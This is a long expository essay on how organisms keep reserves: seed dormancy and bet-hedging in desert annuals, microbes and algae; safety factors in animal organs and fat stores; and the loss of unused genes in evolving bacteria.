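The best field evidence comes from winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert of Arizona. The ecologist Lawrence Venable used 22 years of records on ten species to test whether plants that face more risk hold back more seeds. He measured each species' success in a given year by multiplying the share of seedlings that survived to reproduce by the number of seeds per survivor. On average, a smaller fraction of seeds germinated in species whose success varied more between years, as the theory predicts. The Desert Laboratory attributes the variation to growing-season rainfall, which affects some species more than others.

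The species therefore rank roughly as expected, but predicting their actual fractions is a stricter test of the theory. Jennifer Gremer and Venable built a model to do this in 2014, using 30 years of data and including competition between seedlings. Cuello, Gremer and colleagues added rainfall to the model in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (2019). For each of the ten species, they estimated how rainfall affects a seedling's chance of reproducing and the number of seeds it produces if it does.

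Competition complicates the prediction, because how well a seedling does depends on how many others have sprouted. The researchers therefore looked for the evolutionarily stable germination fraction, at which no rare mutant with a different fraction can spread.

These predictions explained 69% of the variation in germination between species, a good result for a model that did not use the observed fractions. But most of the plants were more cautious than the model predicted, with a smaller fraction of their seeds germinating. Part of the reason may be that the model, for statistical convenience, assigns half a seed per seedling to a year in which reproduction fails. A yield of zero would favor more dormancy. Dormancy may also have benefits that the model leaves out.

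Cuello and colleagues also looked at which traits go with low germination. The survival of dormant seeds had the largest effect. It ranged from 27% a year in *Monoptilon belliodes* to 83% in *Evax multicaulis*, and species whose dormant seeds survived better held back more of them. Species that reproduced better in dry years held back fewer, while those that gained most from wet years held back more. These results fit the theory, but the researchers estimated the effects of three traits from only ten species.

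Seeds might also stay dormant for reasons other than hedging. Some may need a particular temperature or amount of rain. Others may have developed imperfectly, so their delay is accidental. Adondakis and Venable (2004), in *Dormancy and germination in a guild of Sonoran Desert annuals*, exposed seeds of eight species to many combinations of summer heat, summer rain and germination conditions, at different times in the season. Many living seeds did not germinate under any of them. This makes it less likely that they were dormant only because conditions were wrong, though they may have needed a cue that the researchers did not test.

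The experiment can't rule out noise, because a seed that is slow by accident would behave the same way. Venable's comparison is better evidence against noise, since there is no obvious reason for accidental delays to be more common in species with riskier lives. But it is a correlation among species that differ in many ways. Species that germinate cautiously also tend to grow fast in wet years and tolerate drought poorly, so rainfall may have shaped all these traits together.

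### Bacteria that evolved to switch at random

Researchers can watch hedging evolve in microbes. Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues kept 12 populations of bacteria under conditions that repeatedly favored new types of cell. At first, each new type arose by mutation. But two populations evolved a genotype that could produce different types without further mutation. Its cells randomly gained or lost an outer capsule, so there were usually some of each kind.

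One of the switching genotypes had gained nine mutations, and the ninth caused the rapid switching. Leiden University's *Bacteria evolve gambling behaviour* (2009) reports that this mutation changed one of the 6.7 million letters in the bacterium's DNA. But the earlier mutations had altered how it affected fitness, and without them the switching type would not have grown fast enough to appear in the experiment.

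This is direct evidence that selection can produce hedging as well as preserve it. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in nature, because the experiment selected for novelty in every round, which favors random switching about as strongly as any environment could. Even so, only two of the 12 populations evolved switching.

Some bacterial hedging matters for medicine. In a population of genetically identical *E. coli*, a small fraction of cells grow very slowly or not at all. These "persister" cells are more likely to survive antibiotics, and they can rebuild the population afterward. Suppose one cell in 10,000 is a persister and a drug kills all the others. The survivors need about 13 doublings to restore the population, which takes less than seven hours if cells divide every half hour. Before the drug arrives, the persisters slow the population's growth by only about 0.01%.

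Such a small fraction could also be an accident. The amounts of molecules fluctuate in every cell, so a few cells will sometimes stop growing for no useful reason, and they may survive a drug because they are inactive. If selection has adjusted the number of persisters, that number should change with the frequency of antibiotics. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* (George, Wingreen and Reddy, 2025) cites a 2016 experiment by Van den Bergh and colleagues in which persistence in *E. coli* evolved rapidly in response to the frequency of treatment, so selection can change the number of persisters even if they began as accidents.

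### Swimming and resting algae

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga*, studied the freshwater alga *Haematococcus pluvialis*. Some of its cells swim with two whip-like flagella, while others lose their flagella and settle. The settled cells have thicker walls and store more fat and starch. When the team started cultures with only swimming cells in fresh medium, almost 10% had settled by the third day. Biologists had assumed that stress causes cells to settle, but nutrients were still plentiful, with about 97% of the nitrate left on the fifth day. Three other strains behaved similarly.

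The cells also respond to stress. In mildly salty water, half had settled after one day, and at higher salt levels all had settled by the second day. The alga therefore seems to combine hedging with sensing, as a plant with an imperfect cue should.

To measure the trade-off, the researchers compared populations that began with different shares of swimming cells. They grew one set under standard conditions for 11 days and exposed others to stress for ten days. The table shows growth and survival under two stresses, salt and hydrogen peroxide, a chemical that damages cells. The last two rows show growth multiplied by survival, a rough guide to how each population would do if a stress followed 11 days of growth.

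| | All swimming | 80% swimming | 20% swimming | All settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells after 11 days, relative to all settled | 7.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Survival in salt | 9.7% | 18.7% | 22% | 48.1% |
| Survival in peroxide | 2% | 6% | 14.3% | 36% |
| Growth × survival in salt | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Growth × survival in peroxide | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Tang and colleagues argue that the mixed populations are hedging, on the evidence that their growth and survival vary less between conditions. This is weak evidence, since a mixture of two types will usually fall between them whether or not selection favored it. To count as hedging, the mixture must do better over time, and the products in the table suggest that it could. If salt and peroxide alternated, the population with 80% swimming cells would do best, with 0.95 × 0.31, or about 0.29, over the two periods. The settled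 population would have 0.17, and the other two about 0.12 or 0.13.

These products are rough, because the share of swimming cells changes during growth and the researchers measured survival in freshly mixed populations. The result also depends on which stresses occur. In a third test, 43% of the swimming population survived drying, compared with 61% of the settled population. With stress that mild, the swimming population's faster growth easily makes up for its higher losses. Measuring how often wild algae face each kind of stress would show whether the settled cells are worth having.

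### Yeast cells that never adjust

Some wild yeasts make enzymes for their next food before the current one runs out. A yeast population can also leave this preparation to some of its cells. When researchers move genetically identical yeast cells from glucose to maltose, a less preferred sugar, some resume growth after a few hours. George and colleagues call these cells "recoverers". Others, the "arresters", are still not growing after about 24 hours, but they start again if they get glucose. The arresters grow faster than the recoverers on glucose, so keeping recoverers in reserve slows the population's growth while glucose is plentiful.

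George and colleagues modeled a population that moves unpredictably between glucose and maltose. They assumed that cells which grow faster on glucose take longer to adjust to maltose, and calculated which mix of cells would give the highest long-run growth. The best mix never had more than two types of cell, and when it had two, one of them never adjusted to maltose.

This happens because a cell that adjusts very slowly gets little from adjusting, since glucose will probably return before it finishes. Delaying further loses the cell almost nothing and gains it some growth on glucose. By that reasoning, a slow adjuster does better by not adjusting at all. The population then relies on the recoverers to grow on maltose.

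The best mix depends on how often the food changes. If the population almost always has glucose, selection should remove the reserve and leave only arresters. If it spends most of its time on maltose, all the cells should be able to recover. Between these extremes a mixture is best, though under some trade-offs a single type with moderate growth and a moderate delay does better.

The model also predicts that when a population has fewer recoverers, they take longer to resume growth. George and colleagues found this pattern in existing measurements of wild strains, of strains that had evolved under alternating sugars, and of cells that had spent different lengths of time on glucose. But the pattern could have a simpler cause, because the experiments lasted about a day and any cell that needed longer would have counted as an arrester. A strain that is slow to adjust for any reason would then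 seem to have both fewer recoverers and longer delays.

As a better test, George and colleagues propose varying how often yeast switches between the sugars. As maltose becomes more common, the best population should change from one type to a mixture of two and then back to one. A simple difference in how quickly strains adjust would not explain this pattern.

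## Mammals and birds: spare organ capacity and body fat

A desert plant can lose most of its seeds and still leave descendants. A mouse or small bird has far fewer offspring, so it has to survive most bad days itself, using spare organ capacity and body fat. Physiologists have measured some of these reserves and how quickly an animal can enlarge them.

### Safety factors

Engineers measure spare strength with a safety factor, which is the load that would break a structure divided by the greatest load it has to carry. Hicks and Wang (2021), in *Safety factors as a ‘design’ principle of animal form and function*, give the textbook example of a passenger elevator, whose cables must hold 12 times the weight of the full car. An elevator that lifts only food can have much weaker cables.

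An organ's safety factor is its capacity divided by the greatest load it usually faces. If an intestine can absorb 30 grams of sugar a day and the animal never eats more than 15, the safety factor is 2. Physiologists often divide by the normal load instead of the greatest one, which gives a larger number.

The physician Samuel Meltzer applied the idea to the body in a 1906 lecture in New York, before most of the research on it. According to Hicks and Wang, some of his contemporaries thought that living things could not have excess capacity because nature wastes nothing.

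The best safety factor depends on how much the load varies. Suppose the heaviest load in an animal's life averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20, and capacity varies by 10% between individuals. With an average capacity of 150, load exceeds capacity in about 2.3% of animals. With 200, this falls to one in 5,000, and with 300, to about one in 70 million. If every 100 units of capacity lower reproductive success by 1%, going from 150 to 200 is well worth it, but going from 200 to 300 is not. The best safety factor is then a little under 2. If the load varied less, with a standard deviation of 5, it would be about 1.5.

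Tendons fit this reasoning, because the strength of a tendon's muscle limits the load on it. Tendons that store energy during running have remarkably low safety factors, according to work by the zoologist Robert McNeill Alexander that Hicks and Wang quote.

Bones have a larger safety margin. *Estimating three-dimensional outflow and pressure gradients within the human eye* cites measurements that put the safety factor of mammal bones at about 2 to 4, from hopping rats to charging elephants. Engineering codes commonly use the same range. Other published figures run from 3 to 6. Biewener (2005), in *Biomechanical consequences of scaling*, explains why these numbers are uncertain. Researchers usually compare the stress that breaks a bone with the highest stress in normal use, but a bone may deform permanently before it breaks. Repeated loading also weakens it, so the real margin is probably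 smaller.

### The gut of a nursing mouse

The physiologist Jared Diamond and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured the capacity of the mouse gut and then raised the animals' demand for food. *Is mammary output capacity limiting to lactational performance in mice?* (Hammond, Lloyd and Diamond, 1996) describes the method. The researchers removed a mouse's small intestine, cut short sleeves from its upper, middle and lower thirds, and turned them inside out so that the absorbing surface faced outward. They put each sleeve in a warm glucose solution containing a radioactive tracer for two minutes. The tracer in the tissue showed how much glucose a milligram of intestine could take up. They multiplied this uptake by the mass of each third and added the results to get the capacity of the whole small intestine.

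By such measurements, a female mouse that has never bred can absorb about 2.8 times what she normally eats, so with half of her intestine removed she should still be able to absorb 1.4 times her normal intake. In experiments, mice that had lost up to half of their intestine still ate and digested normally. Regrowth helped, as the intestine had returned to its usual mass ten weeks later.

Nursing uses much more of this capacity. A mother's food intake peaks about 15 days after birth, just before the pups start nibbling solid food, and her intestine grows as she eats more. But in litters of more than about eight pups, her intake rises little further and the pups are smaller. Mothers could not raise more than 14 pups, and the gut seemed to set these limits.

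Hammond and colleagues (1994), in *Metabolic ceilings under a combination of peak energy demands*, tested whether digestion limits how much nursing mothers eat by keeping them in the cold, where they also need food to stay warm. They kept females without pups and mothers with about 5, 8 or 14 pups at either 23 °C or 5 °C. Mothers in the cold ate extra food for warmth in addition to the extra food for milk, and so ate more than the mothers with the largest litters at 23 °C. This showed that digestion had not limited how much the mothers at 23 °C ate.

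Part of the additional capacity came from the intestine, liver and kidneys, which grew more than the increase in body size would explain. But capacity did not keep up with intake, and the safety factors of three gut proteins fell toward 1. Two of these proteins work in sequence. Sucrase splits table sugar, and a transporter absorbs the glucose this releases. Their capacities stayed matched as intake rose, so neither had a surplus made useless by the other's lower capacity.

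If the gut didn't limit nursing mothers, the milk glands might have. To test this, Hammond, Lloyd and Diamond surgically removed five of the ten teats from some females before they bred. A five-teat mother with seven pups has the same number of pups per teat as a ten-teat mother with 14, but only half as many to feed. If the gut limited the larger litter, the pups in the smaller litter should have grown bigger, but they did not. Both kinds of mother could regularly raise at most 1.4 pups per teat. The researchers concluded that each gland got too little suckling to produce more milk.

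A later explanation is that a nursing mother can't get rid of heat fast enough. *Limits to sustained energy intake VI. Energetics of lactation in laboratory mice at thermoneutrality* (2003) reports that mothers at 30 °C ate less and raised litters weighing 56 grams on average, compared with 77 grams at 21 °C. *Limits to sustained energy intake*, a later paper with the same series title, points out that pups may also demand less milk when they are warm. Elżbieta Król and colleagues avoided this problem by shaving the mothers, which helped them lose heat without changing the temperature around the pups. The shaved mothers ate more and raised heavier litters, which is hard to explain if the glands or the gut had already reached a fixed limit.

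These explanations differ on what limits milk production, but under any of them a nursing mouse in a warm laboratory has gut capacity, or the ability to grow it, that she can't use to make more milk. A wild mouse nursing in cold weather needs that capacity.

### How good the measurements are

Measurements on pieces of intestine can miss some of the gut's capacity. Steyermark and Diamond's *Optimal design of the digestive system* reports a maximum glucose uptake of 26 millimoles a day in rats that ate 42. Taken literally, this is a safety factor of 0.6, which would mean that the rats absorbed less than two-thirds of the glucose they ate. The method probably underestimated their capacity.

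One likely reason is that it counts only the glucose that transport proteins carry into cells, but some glucose also passes between cells. Price and colleagues (2013) studied this second route in cold mice in *Cold exposure increases intestinal paracellular permeability to nutrients in the mouse*. Earlier experiments showed that mice in the cold eat much more within 2 to 7 days, but their intestines take 5 to 15 days to grow. More absorption between cells could help the mice until their intestines have grown.

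Steyermark and Diamond also infused glucose directly into the rats' blood, bypassing the gut. The rats mostly stayed healthy below 94 millimoles a day, but at 105 and above, glucose appeared in their urine and more of them died. The rest of the body could therefore process about 2.2 times as much glucose as the rats normally ate. Some of this extra capacity may be needed to process glucose that the body makes from other nutrients.

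### Sparrows need time

Laboratory mice have bred in captivity for many generations, so their reserves may differ from those of wild animals. In *Spare capacity and phenotypic flexibility in the digestive system of a migratory bird*, McWilliams and Karasov (2014) measured the reserves of 40 white-throated sparrows caught in Wisconsin. They kept some at 21 °C and let others adjust to −5 °C or −20 °C for at least 12 days. They also moved some of the birds kept at 21 °C straight into the cold.

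Birds adjusted to −20 °C ate 83% more than the warm birds and kept their weight. Birds moved to the cold suddenly ate only about 45–57% more and lost weight, though they had good reason to eat as much as they could. McWilliams and Karasov therefore estimated the immediate spare capacity at about 50%. In an earlier experiment, sparrows given weeks to adjust survived down to about −29 °C and ate 126% more than these warm birds.

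The difference came from growing a larger gut. Sparrows adjusted to the cold had longer, heavier intestines and heavier livers, but each milligram of intestine absorbed no more than before. Two days in the cold produced no measurable growth. A sparrow thus keeps a modest reserve for sudden demand and grows more capacity when the demand lasts. The reserve shrinks to less than 20% as the bird approaches its limit.

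McWilliams and Karasov had expected flying animals to have a small immediate reserve because they have to carry their guts, but the reserves of the mammals they compared were not very different. Immediate reserves ranged from 9% to 50% across the measured species, including hamsters, mice and hummingbirds, except for one bat at 73%.

The table compares these estimates.

| Part or process | Safety factor | Load used for comparison |
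|---|---|---|
| Mammal bones | 2–4 | Peak load in vigorous movement |
| Mouse intestine | 2.8 | Normal intake of a female that has never bred |
| Rat, processing glucose from the blood | 2.2 | Normal intake |
| Sparrow digestion, immediate | 1.5 | Intake at 21 °C |
| Sparrow digestion, after weeks of cold | 2.3 | Intake at 21 °C |

Only the figure for bone is based on a peak load. If we divided the mouse's capacity by what she eats while nursing in the cold, the result would be much closer to 1.

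### Symmorphosis and the lung

If selection removes unnecessary capacity, each part of an organ system should be just large enough for the system's greatest demand. The anatomist Ewald Weibel and the physiologist Richard Taylor proposed this in 1981 and called it symmorphosis. They later tested it with Hans Hoppeler and others. Under this hypothesis, a resting animal can have plenty of idle capacity, but none should stay idle when the animal is working as hard as it can.

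Oxygen supply is a good test of spare capacity because the parts work in series. The lungs take up oxygen, the heart pumps it through the body in the blood, small vessels deliver it to the muscles, and mitochondria in the muscle cells use it. Larger lungs would not help if the heart could not pump the extra oxygen.

The researchers compared athletic mammals with less athletic ones of similar size, such as dogs with goats and horses with cattle. At full effort, the athletic animals use about two and a half times as much oxygen per kilogram. Their muscles contain more mitochondria in about the same proportion, and their hearts and blood can deliver correspondingly more oxygen. These parts fit the hypothesis well, but the lungs do not. A goat's lungs can take up considerably more oxygen than the goat ever uses, while a dog uses most of what its lungs can supply.

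The lung may be an exception because adults can hardly enlarge it. Training gives an animal more mitochondria and a stronger heart, so those parts can stay close to present needs, but the lung has to be big enough from the start. It also has to work in thin mountain air. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers offered them only after finding the mismatch.

The sparrows' intestines and livers grew in the cold, but the pancreas and the gizzard, which grinds food, did not. McWilliams and Karasov regard this as evidence against symmorphosis. The gizzard result is weak evidence, because the birds ate a soft diet that needed no grinding.

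It is harder to decide what would count against the hypothesis. According to the summary of Weibel's *Symmorphosis* (2000), capacity should meet the highest expected demand, "possibly including some safety margin". With a large enough margin, even the goat's lung would fit the hypothesis. Weiss, Lee and Diamond, in *Evolutionary matches of enzyme and transporter capacities to dietary substrate loads*, state a more definite version for the gut, in which safety factors should be modestly above 1 and similar for steps in the same pathway. This version keeps the useful idea that surplus at one step is wasted if the next step can't handle it, but doesn't expect the surplus to be zero.

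### Why two kidneys are not clearly insurance

A healthy person can donate a kidney, but the remaining one makes up for only part of the lost function. Total filtration, the rate at which the kidneys clear fluid from the blood, falls by about half when a donor loses a kidney. The remaining kidney then enlarges and receives more blood. Within weeks or months, total filtration usually recovers to about 60–70% of its earlier level, so the remaining kidney filters roughly 20–40% more than it did before.

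Most kidney donors live for decades without kidney failure. Early studies compared them with the general population and found no extra risk, but hospitals accept only unusually healthy donors, so that comparison was too favorable. Later studies compared donors with people healthy enough to donate, and found that kidney failure was several times more common among donors, although the absolute risk was well under 1% in the first 15 years. So the second kidney provides some protection.

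We may have two kidneys because the embryo develops with matching left and right sides, rather than because selection favored a spare. A kidney forms on each side, as do an eye and a lung. If pairs had evolved as insurance, we might also expect a second heart or liver, because losing either is at least as deadly. Many common threats to the kidneys, such as high blood pressure and diabetes, also damage both at once.

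Symmetry explains the number of kidneys better than their capacity, since two kidneys half the size would be just as symmetrical. Selection could have made them smaller if the extra tissue were useless, so the reserve probably helps, perhaps with injury, infection or the gradual loss of function with age. We can't learn from donor studies how much it helped our ancestors, who had neither modern medicine nor reliable clean water.

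### Fat and hawks

An animal that can't yet absorb enough food can live on its fat for a while. When McWilliams and Karasov moved sparrows suddenly into the cold, the birds' guts were at first too small, and their fat covered part of the shortfall. Afterward they had only about 12–14% body fat, compared with 26–35% in birds that had time to adjust.

Small birds also need fat every winter night. They build it up by feeding during the day and burn it while they sleep. More fat would protect them better against a long night or a morning of snow, yet birds often carry less than they could. One explanation is that a heavier bird takes off more slowly and turns less sharply, so a hawk is more likely to catch it.

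Invented numbers can illustrate how the risks of starvation and predation set the best amount of fat. Suppose a bird with no spare fat has a 32% chance of starving during the winter, and each half gram of fat halves that chance. Suppose also that each gram adds four percentage points to its chance of being caught by a hawk. The total risk is then about 12% with one gram of fat (8 + 4), 10% with two (2 + 8) and 12.5% with three (0.5 + 12). The best amount is about 1.7 grams, where a little more fat would raise the risk of being caught as much as it lowered the risk of starving.

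If most of the hawks disappear and each gram of fat adds only one percentage point to a bird's risk of being caught, the best amount of fat rises to about 2.7 grams. When the hawks return, the bird should lose that extra gram, even though its chance of starving rises from about 0.7% to 2.9%.

Sparrowhawks, which hunt small birds, became rare in much of Britain around 1960 because of farm pesticides, and later recovered. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins (1995) compared these changes with the weights of great tits since 1950, using weight as a rough measure of fat. The tits were heavier when sparrowhawks were scarce.

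Gosler and colleagues showed that individual tits had adjusted their weight, which ruled out the possibility that hawks had produced this pattern just by eating the fattest ones. But other things also changed over those decades. Milder winters or more food in gardens would let a bird manage with less fat, and a historical comparison can't fully separate these effects from the return of the hawks.

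*Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk in the great tit* describes an experiment with model sparrowhawks that gives more direct evidence. Individual wild birds were weighed automatically through the day. When the danger seemed greater, the tits put off gaining weight until later in the day. A bird that does this is lighter for most of the daylight hours, when hawks hunt, and can still be fat enough by dusk, but bad weather in the afternoon may leave it short of food for the night.

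Great tits carry more fat in colder weather. Gosler concludes in *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature* that they optimize their reserves instead of maximizing them. Selection has favored the ability to adjust the reserve in these birds, so each bird can respond to frost or hawks within its own lifetime. They needn't always lose fat when hawks appear, because a hawk that keeps interrupting a bird's meals also makes its food supply less reliable, which is a reason to carry more.

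## Bacteria and cave fish: reserves lost when conditions stop varying

A great tit can regain lost fat within days, but a lineage usually can't regain a lost gene. A long period of constant conditions can therefore remove a genetic reserve permanently.

An unused ability can disappear because keeping it reduces survival or reproduction, so selection favors individuals without it. It can also decay because selection no longer removes the mutations that break it. Or its loss can be a side effect of a mutation that spreads for some other benefit. The result looks the same in all three cases, but selection acts against the ability itself only in the first.

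### Twelve populations that lost ribose

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. His laboratory grew them in a medium whose only sugar was a little glucose. Every day the researchers moved a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, where it regrew through about 6.6 generations. The ancestor could also live on ribose, a sugar that was never in the flasks.

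In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, Cooper (2000) found that the populations quickly lost the ability to use ribose. Within 500 generations, mutants without this ability had taken over 7 of the 12 populations. By generation 2,000, they made up at least 97% of the cells in every population.

When the same change happens in separate populations, biologists usually suspect selection. Cooper isolated seven new mutants from the ancestor and grew each in competition with the ancestor. On average the mutants were 1.4% fitter, give or take 0.4 percentage points. In later experiments, putting the working genes back into two such mutants confirmed the mutants' advantage.

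The ribose genes also disappeared partly because they were deleted unusually often, in about one cell in 18,500 each generation. A mobile piece of DNA sits next to these genes, and in all 18 mutants that Cooper examined, the deletion began exactly where that piece ended. At the usual mutation rate per DNA letter, changes anywhere in the ribose genes would be about 15 times rarer than these deletions, and most would do no harm.

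Starting from one mutant cell, selection alone would have taken about 1,800 generations to bring the mutants to half of a population. Mutation alone would have taken about 12,800. (Cooper gives 18,519, apparently because he used a base-2 logarithm.) Together they would have taken about 780, because mutation supplies many mutants on the first day.

Some populations lost the ribose genes even faster because other mutations, with advantages of around 10%, were spreading at the same time. If one of these arose in a cell without the ribose genes, the loss spread with it, but if it arose in a cell that still had them, ribose users could temporarily recover.

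It is less clear why the loss helps. Deleting 2,000 letters of DNA raised fitness about as much as deleting 7,000, so the benefit doesn't come from copying less DNA. All the deletions removed the switch that turns the ribose genes on, so cells may benefit from no longer making the proteins those genes encode. But breaking a gene can also help by changing how the rest of the cell works. Hottes, Freddolino and colleagues (2013), in *Bacterial Adaptation through Loss of Function*, showed that bacteria can adapt substantially to extreme nutrient shortage through broken genes alone, because the breaks change their metabolism.

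### Most other abilities decayed slowly

Cooper also tested how well the bacteria could use dozens of other foods, with a dye that changes color when cells respire. Most declines in this ability seemed to come early, when useful mutations were spreading fastest. Three of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, yet they had not lost significantly more than the others. He concluded that most of the losses were side effects of adapting to glucose.

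*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) found that the dye test gave the evolved bacteria lower scores than their ancestor even on glucose, where they had clearly improved. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly. After 20,000 generations, growth on the tested foods had risen in 165 cases and fallen in 99. By 50,000 generations, it had risen in 119 cases and fallen in 167.

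The reversal came from the populations with faulty DNA repair, which mutated about 100 times as fast as the others. By generation 50,000 they had 39 rises and 115 falls, while the normal populations still had more rises (80) than falls (52). Cooling the bacteria from 37 °C to 30 °C restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where a fast-mutating strain had stopped growing on a food altogether. We would expect this if many small mutations had made proteins less stable, since unstable proteins often hold together better at lower temperatures.

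The table shows what each cause predicts.

| Evidence | The ability is costly | The ability decays | The loss is a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of losses | Early | Gradual, often late | Early, as useful mutations spread |
| Separate populations | Lose the same abilities | Lose different abilities | Lose the same ones if the same mutations spread |
| Higher mutation rate | Matters less | Speeds up losses greatly | Matters less |
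| Removing only the ability | Raises fitness | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

The first three rows can be misleading because, as Leiby and Marx point out, side effects needn't appear early or in parallel if populations adapt through different mutations. The surest method is to put single mutations into the ancestor and measure the effects of each.

The normal populations kept most of their unused abilities for 50,000 generations, which is surprising if unused capacity reduces fitness. *E. coli* still has to build all its own parts from glucose. *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on these experiments, notes that some of the reactions for using other foods share steps with that process. Selection then preserves the shared steps, much as it preserves overlapping enhancers that each have their own function.

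### Spores that nobody needs

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* has a more elaborate reserve. When food runs out, a cell can turn into a spore, a dormant form that withstands heat, radiation and very long starvation.

Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, estimated that making a spore takes about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, and that reviving it takes another 6.8 billion. Together, that is roughly a tenth of the cell's energy budget. A cell that stays active without growing uses about 1.2 billion ATP an hour to maintain itself, so a spore saves energy after about 7.7 hours. If the active cell can cut its maintenance to a hundredth of that rate, the spore saves energy only after 32 days.

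A spore also takes 8 to 10 hours to form, and after about two hours the cell can't turn back. If food returns while the cell is still forming its spore, its neighbors may be dividing every half hour to an hour. In *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025) frequently gave the bacteria fresh nutrients and saw fewer spores by the fourth of 11 transfers. The replicate populations changed in the same way, in both behavior and genes. Such quick, parallel change suggests selection against making spores when food will soon return.

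If conditions never trigger spore formation, the cell hardly uses the genes for it, so keeping them takes few resources. In another experiment, researchers kept five populations for 6,000 generations in a rich medium that suppressed spore formation. Maughan, Masel and colleagues (2007) used simulations and statistical analysis in *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* to ask why the populations lost the ability, and found that decay by mutation was enough to explain the loss in four of the five.

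Spore formation is vulnerable to decay because it depends on about 5% of the genome, or some 210,000 DNA letters. At the mutation rate that Karakoç and colleagues use, about one cell in 14,000 gets a changed letter in this DNA each generation. That is only about 0.4 changes per lineage in 6,000 generations, and many of those would be harmless. The decay explanation therefore seems to need a higher mutation rate. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* reports that at least one strain from the experiment had mutations in its DNA-repair genes. These would have raised the rate if they came early enough.

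Selection also acted on these populations. Maughan and Nicholson (2011) report in *Increased Fitness and Alteration of Metabolic Pathways during Bacillus subtilis Evolution* that a new variant swept through four of the five between generations 1,000 and 2,000. Brown, Fishwick and colleagues describe a strain from one of the populations that could no longer form spores, swim, take up DNA or make several nutrients, yet competed better than its ancestor. Some of these losses may have helped it, while others may only have accompanied a useful mutation.

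Bacteria grown in rich food don't always lose the ability to form spores. *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication* reports that *B. subtilis* grown repeatedly in a rich broth lost other traits but could still form spores.

### Amino acids from the broth

Some bacteria can make all 20 amino acids they need for protein. This ability is a reserve when their surroundings already supply the amino acids. In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D’Souza and Kost (2016) grew eight populations of *E. coli* with all 20 amino acids in the medium and eight without any.

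After 2,000 generations, six of the eight supplied populations contained mutants that could no longer make at least one amino acid. On average, the mutants needed ten amino acids from the medium, and some needed all 20. They outcompeted their ancestor when the medium contained amino acids and did worse when it didn't. D'Souza and Kost then put individual mutations into the ancestor. Of the seven that caused dependence, four raised fitness in the supplied medium, so decay can't fully explain those four. But many of the mutations affected genes that control other genes, so the benefit may not have come from saving the resources used to make amino acids.

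However, the dependent mutants made up only 0.6% to 7.5% of the colonies in the populations where they appeared. In competition, each type increased in frequency when it was rare. The mutants seemed to use up the free amino acids early and then rely on amino acids from self-sufficient cells, so they did best when such cells were common. Dependent mutants also appeared in three of the populations without added amino acids, where other cells were their only source. Selection can thus favor individuals that lose a reserve while the population as a whole keeps it.

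### What one gene costs

A cell copies even the genes it never uses every time it divides. Copying a typical bacterial gene of 1,000 letters takes about 95,000 ATP molecules, or roughly a millionth of the cell's energy budget, based on figures from Karakoç and colleagues. If carrying an unused gene lowers fitness by the same proportion, selection can still remove it from a large bacterial population.

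Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov generalized this reasoning in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015). They added up the energy a cell uses for a gene's DNA, RNA and protein, and divided it by all the energy the cell uses in its lifetime. This share is smaller in larger cells because they use far more energy in total. Large organisms also tend to have small effective populations, so fitness differences must be larger for selection to act on them despite drift. They concluded that the energy a gene requires is usually enough for selection to act on in bacteria, but often not in larger organisms with strong drift.

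Suppose an animal cell has a thousand times the energy budget of the bacterium. Copying the same gene would then take about a billionth of the budget. With an effective population size of 10,000, that disadvantage is about 100,000 times too small to overcome drift. A gene that makes a lot of protein uses much more energy, so selection may still act against it. These calculations also assume that energy limits reproduction, which isn't always true.

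Karakoç and colleagues applied this to the spore genes. They compared how often a beneficial deletion spreads through a population with how often a neutral one-letter change does. The ratio is

x / (1 − e^(−x)) × (rate of deletions / rate of one-letter changes),

where x is twice the effective population size times the advantage of the deletion. One-letter changes are about 2.8 times as frequent as deletions in *Bacillus*, so deletions spread more often only if selection makes up this difference. That takes an advantage of about 1.3 divided by the effective population size, or more for deletion sizes that rarely occur. Deletions about as long as a gene passed the test.

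This result comes from a calculation, and the laboratory populations did not lose the ability to form spores this way. Maughan, Birky and Nicholson (2008), in *Transcriptome Divergence and the Loss of Plasticity in Bacillus subtilis*, found no large deletions that could explain the loss, so smaller changes must have caused it. But an advantage of one in a million takes more than ten million generations to spread through a large population, so an experiment lasting 6,000 generations could not have shown it spreading. Karakoç and colleagues regard the relative importance of selection and decay as unresolved.

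Losing the ribose genes gave a much larger benefit, raising fitness by 1.4%. Copying their 7,000 letters should take less than a hundred-thousandth of the cell's energy budget, so the gain was about 2,000 times what the saved energy would explain. This is further evidence that the benefit came from stopping what the genes did rather than from having less DNA to copy.

### Small genomes in the ocean and in insects

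Some of the smallest bacterial genomes belong to two very different groups. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most abundant organisms in the ocean, has about 1.3 million DNA letters, compared with about 4.6 million in *E. coli*. *Buchnera*, which lives inside the cells of aphids and makes amino acids for them, has about 0.64 million.

Biologists usually attribute the ocean genomes to selection and the insect ones to drift, for reasons D'Souza and Kost summarize. Free-living ocean bacteria have huge populations and little food, so selection can act on even a small saving. Symbionts pass from a mother insect to her offspring in small numbers, which strengthens drift, and they have little chance to regain lost genes from other bacteria. Their host also supplies many nutrients, so some genes are no longer needed. Mutation in bacteria tends to delete more DNA than it adds, so these genes eventually disappear.

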